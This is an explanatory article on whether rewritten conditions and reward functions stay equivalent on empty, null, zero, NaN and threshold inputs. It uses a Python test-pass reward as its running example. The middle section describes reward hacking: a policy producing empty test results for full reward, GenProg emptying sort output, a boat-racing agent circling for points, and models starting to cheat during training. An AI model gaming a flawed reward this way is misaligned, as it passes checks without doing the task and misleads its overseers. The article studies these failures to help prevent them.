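# Checking that a rewritten condition or reward still means the same on empty, null, zero and boundary inputs

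## What counts as the same condition, and what is a degenerate input?

Programmers often rewrite conditions to make code faster or shorter or to port it to another language, and language models increasingly do this rewriting. The new version should give the same results as the old one, and on ordinary inputs it usually does. The mistakes that a quick look misses tend to occur on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, a missing value, a zero, or a number exactly on a threshold.

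Such mistakes can be common. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six language models to speed up or simplify Python programs, or to return them unchanged if no safe rewrite was available. Of the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and didn't time out, 933 gave a different output from the original on at least one automatically generated input, and 202 of those still passed every test in the benchmark. The models, which include GPT-4o, are now old. The study doesn't sort the failures by type of input, so we don't know what share came from empty lists and similar inputs.

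Programmers can look for such differences by trying values next to the threshold, running both versions on the same inputs, testing general statements on random inputs, or having a solver prove that the two versions agree. All of these methods need an exact definition of "the same".

A *predicate* is a condition that returns true or false for an input. The term also covers a reward function built on such a condition, meaning a function that scores a model's output during training, say with 1.0 for success and 0.0 for failure. A *rewrite* is a new version of a predicate that should keep the old meaning. The *domain* is the set of inputs on which the two versions must agree. The two versions are *equivalent* if and only if

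> for every x in the domain, old(x) and new(x) have the same outcome.

An input x in the domain for which the two functions have different outcomes is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to refute equivalence. A *degenerate input* is an input at the edge of what the code expects: empty, null, zero, not-a-number, or exactly at a threshold. The definition of equivalence doesn't specify what counts as part of an outcome or which inputs belong to the domain, so two people who decide these differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of functions.

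### A reward function and a rewrite of it

Suppose a test harness runs a model's program against some tests and collects the results in a list of True and False values, which Python sums as ones and zeros. The reward is 1.0 if the share of passes is at least a threshold t.

```python
def old(results, t):
    if not results:
        return 0.0
    return 1.0 if sum(results) / len(results) >= t else 0.0
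```

Someone notices that the division is unnecessary, and that removing it makes the guard in the first line unnecessary too, since nothing can then divide by zero.

```python
def new(results, t):
    return 1.0 if sum(results) >= t * len(results) else 0.0
```

With s passes among n tests, s/n ≥ t and s ≥ t·n are the same inequality whenever n is positive. For example, both functions return 1.0 for seven passes in ten with t = 0.5. The functions behave differently in three cases.

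On the **empty list**, the old function returns 0.0 because of its guard. In the new one, the sum and length are both 0, so for any finite t the comparison is 0 ≥ 0, which is true, and a program with no test results gets the full reward of 1.0.

On **None**, Python's null value, the old function again returns 0.0, because `not None` is true. The new function tries to sum None, which raises a TypeError.

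The remaining case, **55 passes in 100 with t = 0.55**, is an ordinary list. Computers store numbers like 0.55 as binary fractions, and Python's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* page explains that most decimal fractions have no exact binary form. Python stores 0.55 as a number that is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ too large. When the old function divides 55 by 100, Python rounds the quotient to that same stored number, so the two sides are equal and the reward is 1.0. The new function multiplies the stored number by 100, which increases the excess to about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Near 55, the numbers Python can store are about 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart. The excess is more than half that gap, so the product rounds up to 55.00000000000001. Because 55 is less than this product, the reward is 0.0.

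This doesn't happen at every threshold. With 29 passes in 100 and t = 0.29, the product comes out as 28.999999999999996 and both functions return 1.0.

### What an outcome includes

An outcome has to include exceptions as well as return values. Otherwise the None case would be hard to classify, since the new function raises an exception there instead of returning. CrossHair, a Python tool that searches for inputs on which two functions behave differently, lets the user choose how strictly to compare exceptions. The user can treat all exceptions as equivalent, require the same type, or require the same type and message. On None, the versions differ under every setting, because the old one returns a value.

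The choice does matter for an automatic rewrite offered by Astral's code checker, Ruff. It replaces `list(x)[0]`, which builds a whole list to get its first element, with `next(iter(x))`, which fetches only that element. On an empty collection, the old expression raises an IndexError and the new one raises a StopIteration, according to Astral's *unnecessary-iterable-allocation-for-first-element (RUF015)*. Astral marks the fix as unsafe partly for this reason, since code that catches IndexError will miss the new exception. The two expressions do agree under the looser rule used by the comparison tool in *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), which counts two programs as agreeing on an input if their outputs are identical or if both fail.

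A function can also change its arguments. CrossHair's documentation gives an example of two functions that should delete the element at position i from a list. Neither returns anything, so comparing return values would show no difference. Given the list [9, 0] and i = −1, one leaves the list unchanged and the other turns it into [9, 9, 0]. Both take the rest of the list from position i + 1, which is 0, the start of the list, when i = −1. Functions can also change files and global variables, which the DIFUZZI tool doesn't yet compare.

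*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) contrasts observational equivalence, on which two programs are equivalent if no larger program can distinguish them, with a stricter test that compares the final values of variables inside the two programs. That test is too strict for rewritten conditions, because rewrites routinely drop or rename intermediate values, as this one drops the quotient. But under the observational notion, the surrounding program matters. If the training code catches every exception and records a reward of 0.0, then None earns 0.0 under both versions, and the difference between them has no effect in that program until someone narrows the exception handling.

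### The old version as oracle

Testing a function requires inputs and a *test oracle*, which is a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats the shortage of automatic oracles as a bottleneck, because tools can generate many inputs but a person often still has to decide what the output should have been.

For a rewrite, this problem mostly goes away because the old version can supply the answer. If the old function returns 0.0 for an empty list, the new one should too. Barr and colleagues point out that regression testing, in which programmers rerun tests after a change, relies on the same assumption about the previous version. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) describes a counterpart for proofs, which checks a program against its older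 version instead of against user-supplied assertions. Its criterion is partial equivalence, which means that if both functions terminate on the same input, they return the same output, so a rewrite that loops forever on the empty list would still satisfy it.

Using the old version as the oracle means treating its mistakes as correct. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) note in *Partial Contracts Suffice* that full equivalence therefore preserves old bugs and rejects any bug fix. Their example is a function that should shrink a box but doesn't shrink its height. If someone repairs the function, a check of the whole box reports a difference. They therefore use a conditional form of equivalence. They choose a property that marks the behaviour worth preserving, and require agreement only on inputs where the old version already had that property. They also compare only the part of the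 output that the property concerns. In the example, the calling code reads only the width, so the repaired function passes.

The running example may well contain an old bug of this sort. If the harness returns None when it crashes, the old reward function has been silently recording infrastructure failures as model failures, and the TypeError is an improvement. A comparison with the old version can't detect this and reports None as a counterexample. The sensible response is to record None as an intended difference, along with the new behaviour, and to keep the old version as the oracle for all other inputs. Barr and colleagues describe the same construction for changed requirements, where newly stated answers override the old oracle on the inputs they cover.

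### Five kinds of degenerate input

| Kind | Why it behaves unusually | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Statements about "all items" are true when there are no items, and an average doesn't exist | The versions disagree: 0.0 against 1.0 |
| Null | Python counts it as false in a condition, but most operations on it raise an exception | The versions disagree: 0.0 against a TypeError |
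| Zero | Division by it fails, multiplication by it erases the other factor, and Python counts it as false | A length of zero wipes out t, which is how the empty list gets its 1.0 |
| Not-a-number (NaN) | Every ordering comparison with it is false, and it isn't equal even to itself | With t = NaN both versions return 0.0 |
| Exact threshold | ≥ and > differ only there, and rounding can push a value across | The versions disagree at 55 in 100 |

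The rule about empty collections is called *vacuous truth*, and it surprises working programmers. O'Hagan (2009), in *any(), all() and empty iterable*, reported false positives because Python's `all()` returned True when there were no items to check. A reply explained this by double negation. "Every item satisfies P" means "no item fails P", which is true of an empty collection. With t = 1, the new reward function checks whether every test passed, so its result on the empty list is logically correct. But it differs from the old function's result, and presumably nobody wanted to reward that case.

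A short condition can treat null and zero the same as an empty list. note.nkmk.me's *How to Use all() and any() in Python* lists what Python treats as false: None, zero of any numeric type, and empty strings, lists and other collections. The guard `if not results` therefore catches all of them, even if the programmer meant to catch only an empty list. Similarly, if a programmer replaces "use t unless it is None, otherwise 0.5" with `t or 0.5`, a threshold of 0 silently becomes 0.5.

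NaN causes no problem in the running example, but it would with a slightly different rewrite. For ordinary numbers, "1.0 if share ≥ t, else 0.0" and "0.0 if share < t, else 1.0" are the same rule. If t is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the first form returns 0.0 and the second returns 1.0. NaN can also affect the comparison of outcomes. Because NaN does not equal itself, a function that returns NaN would seem to differ from itself. CrossHair avoids this by treating NaN return values as equal.

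### Which inputs belong to the domain?

One could reply to the whole list of oddities that nobody sends such inputs. Whether this is a good reply is an old dispute.

In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) argues that each function has a precondition, a statement of what the caller must guarantee, and that if the precondition fails, the function is "not bound to do anything". His example is a function that attaches a new node to a tree and requires that the node not be null. Under this rule, a rewrite of the function could do anything with a null node and still be correct. Meyer's reason is partly simplicity. If every function checks for every possible error, the checks obscure the useful code and add more code that can go wrong.

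A counterargument is Hyrum's Law, a rule of thumb that Google's engineers set out in their book on software engineering: given enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promises. Their example is the order in which a hash table yields its elements. Most programmers know that they shouldn't rely on this order, but programs do anyway. Some languages scramble the order to prevent this, and some code then came to rely on the scrambling as a source of random numbers. On this view, the domain is every input that the old version accepts.

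In the running example, the two positions disagree mainly about None. Meyer says a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an `if` inside the function, never in both, and that handling a special case inside the function widens what it accepts. The old reward function handles the empty list with such an `if`, so by Meyer's rule the empty list is inside the domain, unless someone can show that the guard was redundant from the start. If the documentation promises a list, Meyer would call None the caller's bug, but by Hyrum's Law we should expect that some harness returns None on a timeout and relies on the 0.0.

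| Input | Domain: non-empty lists | Domain: all lists | Domain: whatever the old version returns a value for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | outside | counterexample | counterexample |
| None | outside | outside | counterexample |
| 55 in 100, t = 0.55 | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample |

A difference on the empty list or None can be acceptable if callers promise never to pass them. No reasonable precondition would rule out the input in the bottom row, a list of 100 results with 55 passes, because the function exists to handle such lists.

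For a reward function, it seems best to start from the widest domain and remove inputs one at a time, each with a reason. Dristi and Dwyer's DIFUZZI starts similarly, counting an input as valid if the old program finishes normally on it. One drawback is that this produces counterexamples that don't matter. The old reward function also returns 0.0 for an empty string, for example, and no one cares what the new one does there. But a reward function often has only one or two callers, whose code a person can read in a few minutes, and dismissing a silly counterexample takes even less time. Google's engineers acknowledge that clear promises give some freedom to change code, and that short-lived code with few users needs less caution.

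Narrowing the domain too far can make equivalence vacuously true. If the domain contains no inputs, any two functions agree on every input in it. This can happen by accident when someone writes a precondition that no input satisfies. To guard against this, the tool by Charalambous and colleagues reports a proof with an unsatisfiable precondition as inconclusive.

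## Why does one rare input matter in a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a rare input can become common because training makes outputs with a high reward more frequent. Suppose the old and new reward functions disagree about empty lists of test results, and only one of the 100,000 past attempts in the training logs left an empty list. Ignoring the disagreement would be reasonable if empty lists stayed that rare, but they may not if the new function gives them the full reward.

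The logs can also be misleading if they come from a model trained with the old reward. That reward gave each empty list 0.0, which discouraged the model from producing them. Empty lists may therefore be rare in the logs partly because of the guard that the rewrite removed.

### How the best policy changes

A *policy* is a model's way of choosing outputs, which here comes down to a set of probabilities. Suppose an honest attempt at the task reaches the threshold with probability 0.6, so that it earns 0.6 on average under both versions. Suppose also that the model can produce a program that leaves the harness with no test results. This earns 0 under the old reward and 1 under the new one. If the policy does this with probability q and otherwise makes an honest attempt, its average reward is

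> old: 0.6(1 − q)
>
> new: 0.6(1 − q) + q = 0.6 + 0.4q

The old and new average rewards differ by exactly q, the fraction of cases in which the rare input occurs. In the logs q was 0.00001, so nobody comparing the averages would notice the difference. But the old average is highest at q = 0 and the new one at q = 1, so the best policy for the new reward produces the rare input every time. That policy always gets the maximum new reward without ever solving the task, and the gap between the averages grows to 1.

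The empty list produces a *false positive*, meaning a reward for a wrong output. The rounding case, 55 passes in 100 with t = 0.55, produces a *false negative*, because the new function withholds a reward that the program should have received. A model can still earn that reward by passing one more test, which is what the training should encourage. The exception on None gives the model an incentive to cause it only if the training code turns the exception into a reward.

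An optimiser can exploit a test that an empty output passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an evaluation of GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolving patches and favouring those that pass more tests. MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so it vacuously passed the tests. This weakness was in the original tests and didn't come from rewriting a condition. Also checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught it.

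The same can happen with language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in *verifiers*, the programs or models that check an output and return the reward used in training. In one of those studies, the verifier was a judge that could only accept or reject an output. On a set of maths problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, and this behaviour became entrenched within about 170 steps.

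### What a search finds in a faulty verifier

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) looked for such false positives before training by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many automatically generated awkward inputs. Ray wrote a buggy and a strict verifier for each of three kinds of task: maths answers, JSON tool calls and small Python programs. Both verifiers in a pair judged the same outputs. Over ten random seeds, the buggy verifiers accepted on average 83.2% of the wrong maths answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none.

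Adding a single requirement to the maths verifier cut its false-positive rate from 0.833 to 0.233, which shows how much one missing check can matter. Ray designed the outputs to probe the bugs, so these rates don't measure how often a model would produce such an output.

Ray then let two simple optimisers search for reward. One kept the answer templates that scored well and tried variations of them. The other was a small policy-gradient learner, which held one adjustable number per template and raised it when the template earned reward. The table shows their final-round results against the buggy verifiers.

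| Optimiser | Task | Average reward | Share correct by the strict verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template search | Maths | 0.967 | 0.154 | 0.812 |
| Template search | Tool calls | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.850 |
| Policy gradient | Maths | 0.972 | 0.169 | 0.803 |
| Policy gradient | Tool calls | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.822 |

When the strict verifier was the reward, the gap was necessarily zero, because the same verifier supplied both the reward and the measure of correctness. Ray acknowledges that the strict verifier is a stand-in for the truth and that its zero error rate holds only for the generated cases.

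In a further test, a search that could see only the reward found an accepted wrong answer within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials, and within four queries in all of them. The high success rate mostly reflects the fixed pool of templates the search drew from. If the draws were independent, a 94% success rate after two draws implies that about three-quarters of draws hit an accepted wrong answer. The tasks were toy problems, Ray planted the bugs, and no language model took part in the optimisation.

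Ray also ran some of the cases through math-verify, an open-source answer checker that nobody had sabotaged. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all from one category. Ray attributes this to the two checkers having different rules for what counts as a properly stated answer, so it is as much a difference in specification as a bug.

### How much harm do verifier errors do?

Several studies from 2026 trained real language models with imperfect verifiers, and some found little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems while randomly corrupting the test results. The model finished within 1 percentage point of the clean runs with 20% corruption and within about 2 points with 30%, although the confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses.

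The reason is the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. In the main experiment, Plesner and colleagues flipped every test result in a group with probability p. A flip turns each advantage A into −A, so the expected advantage is (1 − 2p)A. At p = 0.2 this is 0.6A, so on average training still pushes in the right direction, but less strongly.

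That argument holds only if the errors change from one encounter to the next. But the new reward function makes the same error on every empty list, and Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) proposes summarizing a verifier with one number, J, the share of correct outputs it accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. If J is positive, verifier errors mostly slow training, and if it is zero or negative, more training won't help. The paper recommends measuring J early, but for the new reward function an early measurement would be badly misleading. With q = 0.00001, and ignoring rounding, the function accepts every correct program and about 0.000025 of the failures, so J is roughly 0.99998. Once half of all attempts produce no test results, J has fallen to about 0.29.

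Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested persistent errors like these by planting them in a verifier for decimal arithmetic. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Its error rate on correct answers began close to 100%, yet training was only slower, because the model could learn to avoid the error, as one model did by switching to Chinese. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers within an interval around the right one, and performance levelled off too low. When the researchers kept only the half of the interval on one side of the right answer, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse. Ranking these verifiers by their initial errors would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

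Others argue that errors can do harm even when the policy doesn't exploit them. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests the claim of robustness with training labels that are truly wrong, after removing correct ones that had slipped into the supposedly noisy data. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes lowered average scores on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 to 9.8 points, depending on how many labels were wrong. They think the two camps mostly studied different kinds of error, and that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

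*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that naturally occurring false positives do little harm. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 programming tasks, using either the benchmark's original tests (about three per task) or about a hundred generated tests per task. The weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two groups of models ended only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests stayed near 15% throughout, so training wasn't pushing the model towards such programs.

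This is a counterexample to the idea that training will exploit any flaw in a reward, but the flaws differ from the one in the running example. Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest attempts that happened to pass a few weak tests, and each worked on only one task. An empty list earns full marks on every task, so what the model learns about producing one on the first task carries over to the next. Zhang also limits the claim to small models and 400 training steps.

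Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a partial answer to how rare an input must be before it stops mattering, for judges that accept degenerate answers. They define a pattern's *exposure* as the expected number of rewarded examples per training step, which is the number of samples times the chance that the policy produces the pattern times the chance that the judge accepts it. They made the policy more likely to produce the patterns by putting them into its earlier training data, which left the judge's acceptance rates unchanged. Exploitation followed in 12 of their main runs. The first pattern to take off had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

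With 256 samples per step, no pattern in those main runs spread from an exposure below 1.92. Because the new reward accepts every empty list, reaching that exposure would require empty lists in 0.75% of attempts, far more than one in 100,000. Only 19 of the unmodified model's 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns, and runs without the added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

Past frequency still matters because it helps estimate how soon training might find the error. Lyu and colleagues found that as exposure fell, the onset came later, roughly in proportion. This suggests that a longer run could reach rarer patterns, though they didn't test this. Frequency can also jump when the starting model changes. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps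 of reinforcement learning.

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In the running example, exploitation also gains more when the problem is harder. Switching to an empty list gains 0.4 if honest attempts succeed with probability 0.6, but 0.9 if they succeed with probability 0.1.

### Which differences are harmless?

A difference at one input doesn't affect training if no policy can reach that input. For example, if the harness records a failure for every test that didn't run, the list of results is never empty, so removing the guard against empty lists changes no policy's average reward. Evidence that the list is never empty has to come from the harness's code, because a log without empty lists only shows that past policies didn't produce any.

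Two rewards can also differ on every input and still favour the same behaviour. If someone replaces the rewards 0 and 1 with −1 and 1, an input-by-input comparison shows a difference for every failed attempt, but the ranking of policies stays the same. When each attempt earns a single reward, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to all of them never changes which policy is best.

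Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious class of safe changes. They studied tasks with many steps, where designers often add small rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, or *potential*, to each state of the task, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For a move from state s to state s′, the safe addition is

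> F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This constant is the same for every policy that starts there, so adding it doesn't change which policy is best.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of reward shaping that is not potential-based. An agent in a boat-racing game received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing. If the extra reward had been potential-based, without discounting, the agent would have earned exactly zero extra reward for a full circle back to the same state.

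The rewrite in the running example isn't a safe change of this kind. The reward arrives once, at the end of an attempt, so potential-based shaping could only add the same amount to every attempt at a given task, but the rewrite adds 1 for an empty list and nothing for an honest failure. Ng and colleagues also proved that their condition is necessary. Unless we know more about the task, any other change except positive rescaling may make a worse policy optimal.

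If the new function gave an empty list 0.5 instead of 1, honest attempts that earn 0.6 on average would still be the better choice. But on a task where honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, 0.5 would be enough to make the empty list the better choice. Anyone who relies on this argument therefore needs to know the success rate on the hardest task in the training set.

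## What do hand-picked boundary values catch?

*Boundary-value analysis* means choosing test inputs at and next to the points where a condition changes its answer. The technique is old, and Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) made it widely known. It has three steps:

1. Divide the inputs into groups that the code should treat alike.
2. Find the points where one group ends and the next begins.
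3. Test on each of these points and just to either side.

Hiroshima University's *How many test cases are enough?* gives the example of a shop that delivers free on orders of ¥100 or more. A tester would try orders of ¥99, ¥100 and ¥101, and each can catch a different mistake. If the programmer wrote > instead of ≥, the ¥100 order is charged for delivery. If they wrote ≥ 99, the ¥99 order is delivered free. If they wrote = 100, the ¥101 order is charged for delivery. An order of ¥5,000 would reveal only the last of these mistakes.

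In the course text *Boundary testing*, the *on-point* is the value in the condition, and the *off-point* is the nearest value that changes the result. For x ≥ 100 with whole numbers, the on-point is 100 and the off-point is 99. An equality such as x = 100 has two off-points, one on each side.

### Seven tests for the running example

The old reward function has two boundaries. The guard separates empty lists from the rest, and the comparison separates shares of passes below t from those at or above it. With t = 0.5, the shortest list whose share can equal t has two results. A tester might therefore try None, lists of length 0 and 1, and lists of length 2 with zero, one and two passes.

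| Input (t = 0.5) | Reason for the test | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | length 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| `[False]` | length 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| `[True]` | length 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| `[False, False]` | below the threshold | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| `[True, False]` | on the threshold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| `[True, True]` | above the threshold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| `None` | null | 0.0 | TypeError |

The tests catch the empty list and None, two of the three differences. None doesn't lie next to any number, so testers have to remember to add it. According to a DevelopSense column on testing (2006), a tester who tries subsets of any input field's allowed values should also try entering nothing, because the empty set is a subset of every set and entering nothing often reveals bugs.

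Testing both lists of length 1 can catch a mistake that testing only one would miss. If someone rewrote the guard as `len(results) <= 1`, `[False]` would still earn 0.0, but from the guard instead of the comparison. Only `[True]` would expose the mistake. Testers call it *coincidental correctness* when faulty code returns the right answer, and it happens easily in a function with only two possible return values.

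The test on the threshold misses the rounding difference because it uses t = 0.5. Python stores 0.5 exactly, so multiplying it by the length of the list causes no rounding error, and the two versions agree on every non-empty list of realistic length.

Changing t to 0.55 doesn't necessarily help. The share of passes can be exactly 0.55 only if the list's length is a multiple of 20, and the shortest such list, with 11 passes in 20 results, earns 1.0 under both versions. So do lists with 22 passes in 40, 33 in 60 and 44 in 80. Among lists of up to 300 results, the versions disagree only at lengths 100, 180, 200 and 220, and only when the share of passes is exactly 0.55.

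Nothing in the code of either version marks those lengths as special. DevelopSense describes a similar problem with a program that sorted merchants by a four-digit category code. The valid codes weren't sequential and followed no pattern, so no set of boundaries could describe them. For the reward function, a tester is more likely to catch the difference by using the values that training will use. If every task has 100 tests and t is 0.55, the natural on-point is 55 out of 100, which exposes the difference.

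### What the domain strategy guarantees

White and Cohen (1980), in *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing*, worked out when a few tests near a boundary are enough. A program's conditions divide its possible inputs into regions, with one path through the code for each region. White and Cohen call these regions domains, which is a different sense from the set of inputs on which two versions must agree. Under certain assumptions, tests placed within a distance ε of each border detect every border error larger than ε.

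Suppose the old code checked a single variable with x ≥ c*, and the new code checks x ≥ c. The tester tries c and c − ε.

- If c* is greater than c, the old code returns false at c and the new code returns true. The test catches the error however small the shift is.
- If c* is at most c − ε, the old code returns true at c − ε and the new code returns false, so the other test catches it.
- If c* lies between c − ε and c, the versions agree on both tests. The tester misses the error, but it is smaller than ε.

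The test at c also catches a change from ≥ to >. With two variables, the border is a line that can tilt as well as shift, so the tester needs two points on the line and one just off it, between them. White and Cohen show that the number of tests for a region grows only linearly with the number of variables and the number of conditions along the path.

The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- Coincidental correctness doesn't occur, and neighbouring regions compute different results.
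- The program isn't missing a special case that it should handle separately.
- Each condition is a single comparison.
- The border is straight, and so is the correct border.
- The inputs vary continuously.

The rewrite in the running example violates several of these. It dropped the guard, so it is missing a special case. Rounding also makes its border slightly uneven. This is hard to see on paper because, for a fixed t, the border between success and failure is the straight line s = t·n, where s is the number of passes and n is the length.

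Suppose a tester applies the strategy with t = 0.55, choosing 11 in 20 and 44 in 80 as the points on the line and 27 in 50 as the point just below it. The two versions agree on all three. This would leave little room for an error if the new border were straight, but the computed border lies on the line at lengths 20 and 80 and very slightly above it at length 100. Agreement at lengths 20 and 80 therefore doesn't show whether the versions agree at length 100.

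### How many tests are needed?

The number of tests depends on how the tester combines the variables. Testers usually start with five values for each variable: the minimum, the next value up, a typical value, the value just below the maximum, and the maximum. In the basic design, the tester moves one variable at a time through its four non-typical values and keeps the others at their typical values. With n variables, this takes 4n + 1 tests, including one in which every variable is typical. Adding an invalid value below each minimum and above each maximum raises the count to 6n + 1. A more cautious tester tries every combination of values.

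| Design | Number of tests | 2 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable at a time, valid values | 4n + 1 | 9 | 21 |
| One variable at a time, with invalid values | 6n + 1 | 13 | 31 |
| All combinations, valid values | 5ⁿ | 25 | 3,125 |
| All combinations, with invalid values | 7ⁿ | 49 | 16,807 |

The basic design relies on most mistakes showing up when a single variable is at an extreme. Testing combinations of extremes covers mistakes that need two or more at once, but there are soon too many tests to pick by hand.

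For the reward function, the two variables could be the length of the list, from 1 to 100 with 50 as typical, and the threshold, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 with 0.5 as typical. Suppose, generously, that the tester also tries every possible number of passes for each pair. Neither the 9 pairs of the basic design nor the 25 combinations reveal a difference between the versions. The 13 pairs in the design that adds invalid values reveal one, because they include a list of length 0. The 49 combinations reveal only that same difference, once for each of the seven thresholds.

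So the choice of minimum length mattered more than the number of tests. A tester who counts the empty list as a valid input sets the minimum length to 0 and catches the problem even with the design that uses the fewest tests. None of the four designs catches the rounding difference, because it occurs at 0.55, which is neither at an end of the range nor the typical value.

### Boundaries that only one version has

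A tester who reads only the new function sees a single comparison and has no particular reason to try an empty list, because the guard that suggests this test is in the old version. Zhao, Lyu and Min show in *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis of Specifications* that ordinary partition testing, which picks tests from each group of inputs, is relatively ineffective at detecting small shifts in a boundary. They instead derive boundary tests from both the specification and the program. For a rewrite, the old version serves as the specification, so the tester should list the boundaries of both versions and test all of them.

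The rewrite can also have a boundary that the old code lacked. Suppose someone speeds up the reward function by looking at only the first 1,000 results. The old version had no boundary at 1,000, so tests derived from it would probably use much shorter lists and miss the difference.

Even a list of 1,001 results won't reveal the change if nearly all the tests passed. The tester also has to choose results that put the pass rate close to the threshold. With t = 0.5, a list with exactly 500 passes among the first 1,000 results and a failure at the end exposes the change. The old function computes 500/1,001, which is just under a half, and returns 0.0. The shortened version computes 500/1,000 and returns 1.0.

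If a boundary lies inside a library or in how the computer rounds numbers, reading both versions isn't enough to find it, but a tester can look for it by running the code.

### Finding boundaries automatically

Robert Feldt and Felix Dobslaw proposed a way to do this in 2019, which they called the *program derivative*. For two inputs i₁ and i₂ with outputs o₁ and o₂, it is

> PD(i₁, i₂) = distance between o₁ and o₂ / distance between i₁ and i₂

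If two similar inputs produce very different outputs, there is probably a boundary between them. A program can search for such pairs without access to the source code.

This might help with a rewrite like the one in the running example. Suppose adding one result to a list counts as an input distance of 1, and the output distance is the difference in reward. With t = 0.5, the old function returns 0.0 for both `[]` and `[False]`, so the derivative is 0. The new function returns 1.0 for `[]` and 0.0 for `[False]`, so the derivative is 1. For `[]` and `[True]`, the derivative is 1 in the old function and 0 in the new one. Someone who ran a boundary search on each version and compared the boundaries found would see that something had changed at length 0.

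Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic tool, AutoBVA. While evaluating it, they found unexpected behaviour in a built-in function of the Julia programming language and later contributed a fix to its documentation. But a search for the highest derivatives tends to return many pairs from a few sharp boundaries and miss milder ones.

*SETBVE* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues, 2025) keeps a grid of input pairs, placing each pair by features such as how many of its two inputs raise an exception, which outputs they produce and how long the inputs are. Each cell keeps only the pair with the highest derivative, so a sharp boundary in one cell can't displace a mild one in another. The tool first fills the grid with random pairs, then changes them by moving the two inputs closer together and shifting one of them at random. It can also search near the best pairs for more points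 along the same boundary.

On ten functions with integer inputs, SETBVE covered 37 to 82 percentage points more of the grid than AutoBVA. AutoBVA typically stopped improving after 30 seconds, while SETBVE was still finding new boundaries in runs of 600 seconds. In a function that classifies people by body mass index, SETBVE found transitions between categories that AutoBVA missed.

The size of SETBVE's advantage over AutoBVA calls for some caution, because only SETBVE searches specifically for ways to fill the grid. The comparison also measured how varied and sharp the boundaries were, not how many bugs they revealed. SETBVE currently accepts only integers, so it couldn't take a list or None without modification. Someone could run it on a version of the reward function that takes the number of passes and the length as integers, which would allow it to try a length of 0.

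A person still has to work out what each pair means. *Understanding on the Edge* (2026) looks at whether language models can help by explaining boundary tests.

### Do language models write boundary tests?

Programmers increasingly ask a language model to write the tests too. Shi, Luo and colleagues (*Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, 2026) examined which inputs such tests include. They took 895 complex Java functions and had four models write tests for each under four prompting methods, which gave 14,320 tests. They excluded 28%, mostly because the tests didn't compile, failed when run or were empty placeholders. For the rest, they listed the boundary values that applied to each function parameter and checked whether the tests used them.

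The tests covered true and false in about 93% of cases. They covered null in only 34.8%, an empty string or collection in 38.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. Negative and empty inputs were among the least covered even in 700 simpler functions that the researchers gave to two of the models.

The prompt made a large difference. With the simplest method, the model saw the function and wrote the tests in one step. With the most elaborate of the researchers' own prompts, it planned the tests, wrote them, and then had one chance to improve them after seeing which planted faults they had missed. The table shows the percentage of applicable values that each method covered. It omits Qwen3-Coder-30B because 65% of that model's tests were unusable.

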